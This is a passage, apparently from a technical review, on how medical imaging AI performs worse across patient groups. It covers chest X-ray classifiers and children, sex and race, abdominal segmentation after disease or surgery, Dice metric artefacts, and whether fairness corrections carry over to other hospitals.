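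All eight models lost more than 10 points of AUC on children at every depth. AUC does not depend on outlines, so the Dice artefact cannot explain the loss, but its size varied widely between models. With only the final layer trained, RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays, fell from 92.3% in adults to 79.2% in children. DINOv2, which has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on everyday photographs, fell from 83.4% to 57.2%. Pretraining on medical images did not guarantee a smaller drop, since BioViL-T, which was pretrained on chest X-rays and their written reports, fell from 80.7% to 39.2%. That is worse than guessing, so the features it associated with disease in adults tended to indicate the opposite in the child dataset.

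Adapting the models more deeply to adult data raised their mean AUC in children from 60.7% to 65.8% and then 69.0%. But RAD-DINO barely changed, and two other medical models did best in children when only their final layer was trained. More training on adult data can apparently overwrite general features that would have carried over to children, similar to the forgetting described above.

It is unclear how much of the loss is due to age, because the adult and child images come from different datasets with different labelling rules. In the adult training set, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Some diseases were also rare among the children, which makes the scores for those diseases unstable.

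Comparing younger and older children within one group avoids part of this difficulty. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial tool for adults on 958 children and found an AUC of 0.96 at ages 7 to 14 and 0.91 at ages 2 to 6. The tool caught a similar share of abnormal images in both groups (86% and 88%), but it raised false alarms on 26% of normal images in the younger children, compared with about 10% in the older ones.

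## Abdominal organs that differ by sex, age, disease and past surgery

Adults also differ from one another in the size and shape of their organs, so a network trained on one sex or age group may do worse on another. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) measured this on CT scans of 1,582 people from two public datasets. They trained segmentation networks on one sex or one age group and tested each network on both. A fair comparison keeps the test patients the same and changes only the training group, which gives a performance gap:

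gap = (D_other − D_same) / D_same

D_same is the Dice score of a network trained on the test patients' own group, and D_other is the score of a network trained on the other group. A negative gap means the mismatch lowered the score. Comparing one network's scores on men and women would be less informative, because one sex may simply be harder to segment.

In one dataset, a sex mismatch between training and test patients lowered Dice on men's kidneys by roughly 6%, enough to reduce a score of 0.95 to about 0.89. In the other dataset, there was almost no loss. In some cases, a network trained only on men did better on women than one trained on women. Sex matching alone can't explain these results. Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of organ shapes in the training set matters more than demographic matching. If the men in a dataset have more varied kidneys than the women, a network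 trained on the men may learn more of the shapes that also occur in women.

### Shape diversity or demographic balance

The evidence for this hypothesis is a correlation with the spread of organ volumes, and volume is a crude proxy for shape. A long, narrow kidney and a short, wide one can have the same volume. Čevora and colleagues also compared many combinations of sex, age, organ and dataset, so some surprising results could be due to chance. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold. The men and women in a hospital archive may also differ in body weight, illness or type of scan. A better test would use training sets with the same mix of sexes but different ranges of organ shape.

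The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a smaller organ, so the score itself adds a difference between the sexes, because women's organs are smaller on average. Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, measured this effect without using any model. They took expert-checked MRI outlines from 25 men and 25 women and moved every boundary inwards or outwards by the same distance. A 1 mm error lowered women's Dice scores by about 0.03 more than men's for small structures, 0.01 more for medium-sized ones and no more for the lungs and liver. With a 3 mm error, the difference was 0.06 for small structures. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between men and women on an adrenal gland is therefore not evidence that a model is unfair.

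This artefact cannot explain the loss on men's kidneys, because men have larger kidneys and the comparison uses the same patients. In *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Foundation Models* (2024), a well-trained nnU-Net segmented the livers of underweight women significantly worse than those of underweight men. The artefact does not explain this result either, because it is close to zero for an organ as large as the liver. The problem appeared when the researchers divided the patients by both sex and body mass index, and dividing them by sex alone would not have revealed it.

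Later evidence on the hypothesis is indirect and comes mostly from outside the abdomen. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) varied the sex and race of the people whose scans were used to train models to segment the nucleus accumbens, a small brain structure. Race affected accuracy more than sex did, and nnU-Net was the method least sensitive to either. Most models were also less accurate overall after training on Black participants than after training on white participants, so here too the choice of training group had an effect apart from whether it matched the test group. Manual outlines showed a difference in the structure's volume between racial groups, but outlines from models with biased training data did not, so these errors can change research findings.

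*Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 brain-tumour segmentation models on 648 patients. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure and the part of the tumour, while the choice of model accounted for only 4% to 22%. Six recorded characteristics, including sex, age, tumour grade and molecular diagnosis, together explained only 2% to 28%. Sex had a small effect and age an inconsistent one, but a diagnosis other than glioblastoma lowered the Dice score for one part of the tumour by 1.37 standard deviations. These results support the part of Čevora and colleagues' argument that says demographic labels are poor summaries of what makes a patient difficult for a model, but they don't show that variety of shape is the missing factor.

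The wrong kind of variety in training data can also cause problems. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen et al., 2026) tested whether measures of a training set's diversity predict the accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers. Measures based only on variety within the images or the patient data had limited correlations with AUC. The Fréchet inception distance did better, but it measures how far the features of one set of images lie from those of another, so the result may reflect similarity between the sets more than variety. Adding images from another scanner led to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on incidental clues instead of signs of the disease.

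Bias may arise from parts of the image outside the organ. According to King's College London's *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI*, researchers reduced racial bias in heart MRI segmentation by automatically cropping each image to the heart. Cropping removed misleading features outside the heart, which adding more varied heart shapes would not have done. Accuracy rose for both Black and white patients, and bias fell further when the team also oversampled, showing the network scans from the under-represented group more often.

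### Polycystic kidneys and livers

Disease can change an organ far more than sex or age does. In polycystic kidney disease, fluid-filled cysts replace much of the normal tissue, and the kidneys can grow to many times their usual size. In *Role of Image Acquisition and Patient Phenotype Variations*, Kline, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023) used this disease to separate the effects of disease and scan type. They collected four training groups of 100 CT scans each, from healthy people and patients, with and without an injected contrast agent that brightens blood-rich tissue, and made two more groups of 100 by mixing scans. They trained an nnU-Net on each group, then tested all six networks and TotalSegmentator on non-contrast scans from another 100 patients with the disease. The table gives mean Dice scores.

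| Training scans | Right kidney | Left kidney | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no contrast | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Healthy, contrast | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Polycystic, no contrast | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Polycystic, contrast | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Polycystic, both scan types | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four groups, 25 scans each | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
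| TotalSegmentator as supplied | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the right kidney, training on non-contrast scans of healthy people gives a relative performance gap of −34% (0.64 versus 0.97). The scan type is the same, so the disease probably causes most of this gap.

A change of scan type alone lowered the score on the right kidney by 0.02, and a change of disease alone lowered it by 0.33, but both changes together lowered it by 0.93, far more than the sum of their separate effects. A likely reason is that contrast agent brightens healthy kidney tissue but not the fluid in a cyst, so a network trained only on bright kidneys fails to recognize a large grey mass of cysts. Results on the spleen, which the disease hardly alters, support this explanation. The two networks trained on healthy people scored 0.91 and 0.90 on it, so the absence of contrast did little harm when the organ looked normal.

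The networks failed by missing kidney tissue. TotalSegmentator found only 37% of the right kidney on average, although 99% of what it marked as kidney was correct. The low Dice scores can't be an artefact of small organ size, because these kidneys averaged about 1,100 ml, compared with less than 200 ml in the healthy groups.

The results are also consistent with a benefit from shape diversity, but they don't separate it from the effect of matching the test patients' disease. Right kidneys ranged from 110 to 247 ml in the healthy group without contrast and from 79 to 7,538 ml in the corresponding patient group, which also had the same disease as the test patients. Kline and colleagues did not test any network on healthy people, which would have helped to distinguish the two effects. The mixed group from all four sources suggests that exact matching is unnecessary, since only 25 of its 100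 scans had the same combination of disease and scan type as the test set.

Among the patients scanned with contrast, no right kidney exceeded 1,192 ml, while those in the test set reached 3,257 ml. Women made up 71% of this group, compared with 47% of the test set. A network trained on these patients' scans still scored 0.95. It had apparently learned what cysts look like, and this mattered more than covering the full range of volumes or matching the test set's sex ratio. For this disease, the spread of kidney volumes is therefore a poor measure of whether a training set is diverse enough.

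Kleiß, Arndt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of liver segmentation using nn-UNet TotalSegmentator*, found the same contrast between size and appearance in livers. TotalSegmentator had a mean Dice score of 0.980 on 67 healthy livers and 0.979 on abnormally enlarged ones, but only 0.656 on polycystic livers. It also scored significantly lower on livers with cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen, and on "beavertail" livers, a harmless variant in which the left lobe stretches towards the spleen. The study divided 55 unusual scans into eleven groups, so each group's score comes from only a few patients, but enlargement alone seems to have had almost no effect on accuracy.

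### Organs that are no longer there

When a surgeon has removed an entire organ, its correct segmentation is empty, but networks often mark the organ anyway. *HALOS* (Rickmann, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls this failure organ hallucination and reports false gallbladders inside the liver, in the intestine, and in the hollow of the liver where the real one had been. In radiotherapy planning, a false outline can distort the calculated dose to healthy organs.

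Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario*, measured how often segmentation networks mark organs that have been removed. They trained seven networks on CT scans of 220 patients with no organs removed, then tested them on 74 patients who had lost at least one whole organ. nnU-Net marked a missing gallbladder in 68% of cases, a missing right kidney in 33% and a missing left kidney in every case. Averaged over eight organs, the rate was 60% for the best network and 94% for the worst. These averages give each organ equal weight, although 40 patients had no gallbladder and only three had no left kidney, according to *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026). The rates also don't measure the size of the false organs, because Luo and colleagues used a measure from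 Rickmann and colleagues that counts one wrongly marked voxel as a hallucination.

The Dice score works poorly when an organ is absent. If the reference region B is empty and the network marks nothing, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. If the network marks anything, the overlap is zero, so the score is 0 whether it marks a single voxel or a complete kidney. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule for absent organs. Excluding them from the average also leaves out every hallucination. The rule of Rickmann and colleagues gives 1 for a correct blank and 0 for any false mark, so a few stray voxels can lower the score from 1 to 0.

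This rule can make remaining organs look worse than they are. In Luo and colleagues' results, nnU-Net's mean score for the gallbladder fell from 0.806 in patients without surgery to 0.547 in those who had lost an organ. Of these 74 patients, 34 still had a gallbladder. Among the other 40, nnU-Net marked a false one in about 27 and correctly left 13 blank. If the 34 real gallbladders had scored 0.806, exactly as before, the mean under the 1-or-0 rule would be

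(34 × 0.806 + 13 × 1 + 27 × 0) / 74 = 0.546

This is almost exactly the reported score, so hallucinations could explain the whole drop, with no loss of accuracy on the gallbladders that were still present. However, scores also fell for some other organs, such as the duodenum, where the score went from 0.72 to 0.65 even though every patient had one.

Adhikary and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in the same collection. They used an nnU-Net trained on AMOS and set thresholds to keep the average share of missed tissue at or below 10% for each organ. On Luo and colleagues' patients, seven of the twelve organs exceeded that limit. But the average was 11.1% in patients without surgery, 11.1% after removal of part of an organ and 12.2% after removal of a whole organ. Past surgery therefore explains little of the failure on the organs that remained, although the measure does not count false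 marks on missing organs. Adhikary and colleagues could not identify the main cause, partly because the dataset lacks details of scanners and protocols.

### Why networks fill the gap

Abdominal organs nearly always lie in the same arrangement, so a network can learn to rely on position as well as appearance. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (2026) tested this by flipping CT scans from left to right, which leaves each organ's texture and size unchanged. On the mirrored scans, the networks almost entirely failed to recognise the spleen and gallbladder, with mean Dice scores of at most 0.007 against the predictions on the original scans. The liver scored below 0.4, while the aorta, heart and colon scored about 0.75 or above. The failure to recognise a spleen on the wrong side implies that the networks rely heavily on position, so they may also label an organ in its usual place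 after it has been removed. The experiment did not test this, since it removed no organs.

Developers sometimes have good reason to keep this reliance on position. Kline and colleagues switched off mirroring during training because they wanted their networks to distinguish the left kidney from the right.

The training loss can contribute as well. Rickmann and colleagues used a Dice loss with a small constant ε:

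loss = 1 − (2|A ∩ B| + ε) / (|A| + |B| + ε)

When the organ is absent and the network correctly marks nothing, this loss is 1 − ε/ε = 0. Some programs put ε only in the denominator. The loss is then 1 whether the network marks nothing or marks a whole organ that isn't there, so it doesn't train the network to leave the space empty.

Even the better version gives large and small hallucinations nearly the same loss. With ε = 1, the loss is 0.999 for a false organ of 1,000 voxels and 0.990 for one of 100 voxels. Cross-entropy, the other part of the loss, still penalises each wrong voxel. Rickmann and colleagues also tried a published alternative with a much smaller ε and larger batches, but it increased hallucinations.

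### Telling the network what is missing

Gallbladder removal is common enough to provide training examples. Rickmann and colleagues found 701 people who had had the operation among 19,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained an nnU-Net-style network on 42 MRI scans, nine of them from people without a gallbladder, and tested it on 352 UK Biobank participants without one. The network still marked a gallbladder in 26% of them. Showing it those nine scans more often during training lowered the rate to 19%, so their rarity in the training set explained only part of the errors.

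If the hospital's records show that a patient has no gallbladder, a program can delete any region the network labels as gallbladder. This removes every hallucinated gallbladder, but where the network has mislabeled liver as gallbladder, the deletion leaves a hole in the liver segmentation.

HALOS, the method that Rickmann and colleagues propose, gives the network this information before it draws the outlines. A classifier learns from 1,248 further scans, labelled only for whether the gallbladder is present. Its answer, or the surgical record if there is one, then adjusts the segmentation network's internal feature maps:

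F′ = αF + β

F is a feature map, and a small network calculates α and β from the map and the answer. This lets the segmentation network strengthen or suppress features depending on whether the organ exists. The rate of false gallbladders fell to 0.6%, or about two of the 352 patients, when the answer came from surgical records, and was 3.1% when it came from the classifier. Training the classifier and the segmentation network together without this connection left the rate at 15%, so most of the benefit came from passing on the answer. The network did not miss more real gallbladders, which shows that HALOS had not simply learned to mark fewer of them.

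HALOS worked less well for kidneys, which surgeons remove less often. On a UK Biobank test set with only two missing right kidneys, the ordinary network hallucinated both. HALOS still did so 70% of the time, though it marked far fewer voxels. Its classifier was little better than chance at recognising a missing right kidney, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. The training data contained too few examples of missing kidneys, and this problem will be greater for rarer operations.

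A size filter needs no medical history, but it removes only small errors, not a false kidney large enough to look real. *FennecSeg* (2026) deletes isolated pieces smaller than about 0.34 ml, which are mostly stray marks labelled as organs outside the scanned area. This raised the mean Dice score on validation scans from 0.878 to 0.882.

### Remnants, cavities and metal

Results have been less consistent for operations that leave part of an organ behind. Luo and colleagues also tested their seven networks on 22 patients who had lost only part of an organ. They described a general fall in performance, but the averages fell for only four of the networks. The other three did as well as on patients without surgery, or slightly better. With so few patients and so many possible operations, poor performance on a particular kind of remnant could easily be lost in the average.

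Kleiß and colleagues' liver study shows how a good Dice score can conceal such trouble. Clinical ratings were often worse than the scores suggested, including for patients who had lost half the liver and for those with ablation defects, the scars and cavities left when doctors destroy a tumour with heat or cold. A cavity may occupy only a small share of a liver, so a network can fill it in and lose little overlap. The mistake can still matter to a surgeon or radiotherapist working near the cavity. (Organs that surgeons displace or cut during an operation raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

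Training on postoperative scans is one solution. *MKNet-family architectures for auto-segmentation of the residual pancreas after pancreatic resection* (Böhm, Andel and Akkermans, 2025) presents networks developed specifically for the part of the pancreas that remains after surgery. These networks outlined it more accurately than earlier approaches.

Metal implants change the body and degrade the image, so they combine population shift with an effect like acquisition shift. *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system for side-view X-rays of the lower spine that erases the metal, fills in the bone likely to be behind it, and then segments the vertebrae. At the institution that supplied the training data, the system raised the mean Dice score from 0.814 to 0.870 and reduced the error in the angle between two of the lowest vertebrae from about 16° to 4.7°.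 At another institution, the angle error fell only from about 14° to just under 10°, and the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The system rejected about 65% fewer implant X-rays at both institutions, so the outside hospital obtained many more measurements, but their accuracy did not improve comparably. The comparison cannot show whether different implants, patients or X-ray equipment caused the weaker result. Filling in hidden bone is also a guess based on the spines in the training set, and a plausible guess can put the edge of a vertebra in the wrong place and still pass a quality check.

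## Chest X-ray diagnosis across sex, race and age

Chest X-ray models mostly classify images rather than draw outlines. A model scores each image for a dozen or more labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. Since 2020, researchers have argued over why these models make more mistakes on some groups of patients than on others. Anatomy is one possible explanation. Doctors may also overlook disease in certain groups, which puts errors in the labels, or a threshold may suit one group better than another.

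Most of the evidence comes from three public US collections, which together hold about 700,000 images: ChestX-ray14, from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland; CheXpert, from Stanford; and MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so mistakes by either the radiologists or the software end up in the reference answers.

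### Sex balance and underdiagnosis

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks on NIH X-rays of only men or only women. They used the same number of images of each disease for both sexes and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. AUC fell consistently when a network was tested on the sex missing from its training data, and the same happened with two other network designs and on CheXpert. When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the network still did significantly worse on that sex than a network trained on an even mix. Training on an even mix worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

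Larrazabal and colleagues attributed the drop to anatomy, specifically to structural differences between male and female images. They also concluded that variety in the training data helps a model generalise, which is similar to the hypothesis about organ shapes in the previous section.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked at one particular mistake, calling a sick patient healthy. Their models predicted a label called "no finding" along with the diseases. For a group of patients s, the underdiagnosis rate is

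P(model predicts "no finding" | the patient has a finding, s)

They trained a network on each of the three collections and on all three combined, five times each, and used a single threshold for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the NIH collection, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The over-80 group was tiny, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

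Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often the models reported disease in healthy patients. Groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer of these errors. If the models were simply less reliable for such groups, both kinds of error should have risen, so the team concluded that the models were selectively labelling these patients as healthy. The team feared that the models were amplifying a bias in medical care, because doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups.

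### One threshold for two groups

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that this experiment could not identify the cause, partly because of its single threshold. Suppose a model gives ten patients in each of two groups a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital counts a score of 50 or more as disease. Every score in group B is 15 points below its counterpart in group A.

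| Group | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 70, 55, 45 | 60, 40, 35, 25, 20 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 75, 65, 55, 40, 30 | 45, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In both groups, the model scores the sick patient higher than the healthy one in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92 in each. Yet the model misses 20% of the sick patients in group A and 40% in group B. Group B also has fewer false alarms, the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed. A threshold of 35 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A without changing the model.

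One reason why a whole group might score lower is that disease is less common in it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the image = odds of disease in the group × likelihood ratio of the image

In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 have the label "no finding", against 21% of Black women under 40. The odds of some finding are 93 to 7 (about 13) in the first group and 79 to 21 (about 4) in the second. If an X-ray's appearance is ten times as common without disease as with it, the probability of disease is 57% for a patient in the first group and 27% for one in the second. With a threshold of 50%, a well-calibrated model that could distinguish the groups would classify the first patient as ill and the second as healthy on the same evidence. It would not need to detect race to do this, since detecting signs of age would produce part of the same shift.

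Bernhardt and colleagues also argue that if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, the same pattern in an image is labelled as disease in some patients and "no finding" in others. Changing the threshold can't correct this, and they consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, if not the only one. Because the test images have the same faulty labels, a model that reproduces the doctors' bias can look fair, while a model that detects the overlooked disease is scored as wrong. The labels are noisy even without this bias. The software's "no finding" label in CheXpert had an F₁ score of only 0.76 against radiologists' own readings.

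None of this makes a missed diagnosis less harmful. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that a lower rate of disease in a group does not excuse missing more of its sick members. The objection matters because it determines whether the remedy is a different threshold, new labels or a better model.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested whether the make-up of the test sets could explain racial disparities in missed findings on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients with a finding were wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was about 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, although the AUC was similar across racial groups. When they redrew the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of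 disease, the rates for all groups moved close to 20%. When they tested each model on the other hospital's patients, the original disparities largely remained. Both results suggest that the disparities came from the make-up of the test sets rather than from something the models had learned in training.

Resampling a test set helps explain a performance gap, but the gap remains in hospitals, which cannot choose their patients' ages and diseases. Resampling also left one disparity unexplained. The models still detected fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, and in CheXpert the AUC for these patients was also lower.

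### Reading race from an X-ray

A model can shift its scores by race only if something in the image is related to race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; journal version *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. For Black patients, the main model's AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 in each of three collections, and 0.96 to 0.98 when a model trained on one collection was used on another. The practices of a single hospital are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

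Self-reported race is a social category, so Banerjee and colleagues looked for a physical characteristic that might serve as a proxy for it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. When they dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.94 or higher. In most cases, a network could predict race nearly as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. They did not find the source of the signal, but acknowledged that many small differences might together reveal race.

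Results vary by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart at several institutions, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups.

Banerjee and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer on its internal features to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They inferred that disease models probably pick up racial cues and use them in diagnosis.

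Glocker and colleagues showed that the second half of this inference does not follow. The last internal layer of their network holds 1,024 numbers, and the disease output is a weighted combination of them. Race may be readable from combinations that the disease output hardly uses. The group repeated the frozen-network test on CheXpert with several networks. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78 both with a network trained to detect disease and with one trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race in X-rays. A network with random weights reached 0.67.

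To test more directly whether the models used race to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. This neither improved nor worsened disease detection, and the directions in feature space that best separated the races differed from those that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the models used race to detect disease, but cautioned that their methods, which relied partly on inspecting plots, could miss weak effects.

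### Breast tissue and chest drains

Breast tissue could explain why some models do worse on women even when women supply all the training images. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lung behind it underexposed, and its shadow also makes the bases of the lungs harder for radiologists to examine.

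In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested whether physical differences between the sexes explain the bias, using the NIH and CheXpert collections. Because some patients have only one X-ray and others more than a hundred, they used one image per patient, choosing an image with the disease if there was one. They then trained networks on sets with no women, half women or only women.

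For pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung, Weng and colleagues found that networks did better on men in the NIH collection, regardless of the share of women in the training data. In CheXpert, the networks did better on women. Breast tissue absorbs X-rays the same way in both collections, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that reverses between them. The researchers also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. When they tested networks trained on one collection on images from the other, the large pneumothorax gap appeared only with NIH test images, whichever collection the training images came from.

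These results are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. Changing the sex ratio of the training set affects accuracy on a fixed group of test patients, as Weng and colleagues also found for some diseases. But this effect does not explain why one sex remains harder to diagnose after the ratio has changed.

Treatment may be one reason models diagnose some groups more accurately than others. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, which then shows up on X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain, and did worse on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The models had partly learned to detect the treatment. If drains are more common among the men with pneumothorax in a test set than among the women with it, a model will appear better at diagnosing men, even if their lungs look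 no different. This shortcut is also most harmful for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### Moving a corrected model to another hospital

Models can use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, just as they can use a chest drain. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to test whether methods that suppress such shortcuts still work on other datasets. The models covered four labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together) and six training methods.

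Before any correction, error rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose internal features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. This is stronger evidence for demographic shortcuts than Glocker and colleagues found, but a correlation doesn't prove that the models use them. Ageing changes the heart and lungs, so the features of a model that relies on signs of disease may also reveal age.

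One family of corrections gives extra weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Another trains a second network, called an adversary, to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first network learns features that detect disease but make the group hard to predict. Both approaches worked on patients from the same hospital as the training data. The uncorrected models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80, and the corrections closed this gap with little change in AUC. However, they made other measures worse. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well a predicted probability matches the actual frequency of the label.

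Fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR patients with the gap on patients from five other datasets, for 16 combinations of label and patient grouping. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a high AUC on the other datasets. For the fairness gap, the correlation ranged from 0.98, for pleural effusion and age, to negative values in five combinations, where the models that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere.

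A simple identity shows how a fair model can become unfair without anyone changing it:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

One model trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap in underdiagnosis at Stanford. On the Boston patients, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. As in the threshold example, this could happen if the mix of ages and diseases changes differently for women and men, because their scores may then shift by different amounts around the same threshold.

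A developer who cannot test at the new hospital has to choose a model using data from the old one. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and patient grouping, models whose features encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps between patient groups, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training did best on average among the six methods. Because these results are averages, a hospital still has to check the model on its own patients.

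Some newer models learn from radiologists' written reports instead of a fixed list of labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, CheXzero, on five collections from three countries. On 666 CheXpert images with radiologists' labels, it matched or outperformed three radiologists on the findings shown, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between adults under 40 and over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

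Some of these gaps were measured on very few patients. The largest, 100 points between age groups, concerned a breathing tube that appeared in only 163 images. The comparison with radiologists uses one threshold for everyone when measuring errors, so it does not show whether CheXzero ranks patients less accurately within some groups or only gives those groups lower scores. When the three radiologists guessed patients' race from 480 X-rays, they did only marginally better than chance, whereas CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. This suggests that human supervision would be a weak safeguard against racial shortcuts.

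### Evidence from 2026

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined ranking and thresholds separately on a much larger scale. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on the features of nine pretrained networks and compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But at the shared threshold, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases, as in the example with groups A and B.

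The pattern persisted in another 299 classifiers, including some built on networks pretrained with racially balanced data and some on a network with random weights, so balancing the data did not solve the problem. Because 117 classifiers showed no significant differences, worse ranking is unlikely to be the main cause of racial gaps within these two hospitals. This does not prove that ranking is equal across groups, particularly since the test data included only 552 Hispanic patients.

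*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUCs between 0.752 and 0.767 for four racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, so no group had consistently much worse results. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 0.069, but this gap is above zero even when a model works equally well for everyone, because chance affects each group's score, especially in small groups.

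Kim and colleagues also tested whether classifiers use the demographic information in their features. They removed the part of the features that linearly predicted a characteristic, then retrained the classifier. Sex was easy to predict from the features (AUC 0.942), but removing it lowered disease detection by less than 0.001. Race was less predictable (0.83), and removing it lowered detection by 0.0015 and left the racial gap almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it lowered detection by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. The classifiers relied most on conditions that often accompany the finding they were detecting.

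This supports Glocker and colleagues' distinction between the information a model's features contain and the information it uses to make predictions. However, the method removes only linear traces, and a small neural network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. If hospitals retrain the whole model instead of just adding a final layer, it might use that remaining information.

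Age affects these models differently from race and sex. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a newer network tested on the NIH collection. Its AUC, averaged over all labels, differed by at most 0.003 between men and women, though averaging can hide sex gaps that run in opposite directions for different diseases. The average was 0.770 in people under 40 and 0.821 in those aged 40 to 59, so the model was worse at ranking the younger patients. Several of the diseases are rarer in the young, and age visibly changes the body, so some reliance on age may be medically sound. Kim and colleagues found that removing age lowered AUC by 0.012, far more than removing sex or race. An earlier section covers the even larger anatomical differences in children.

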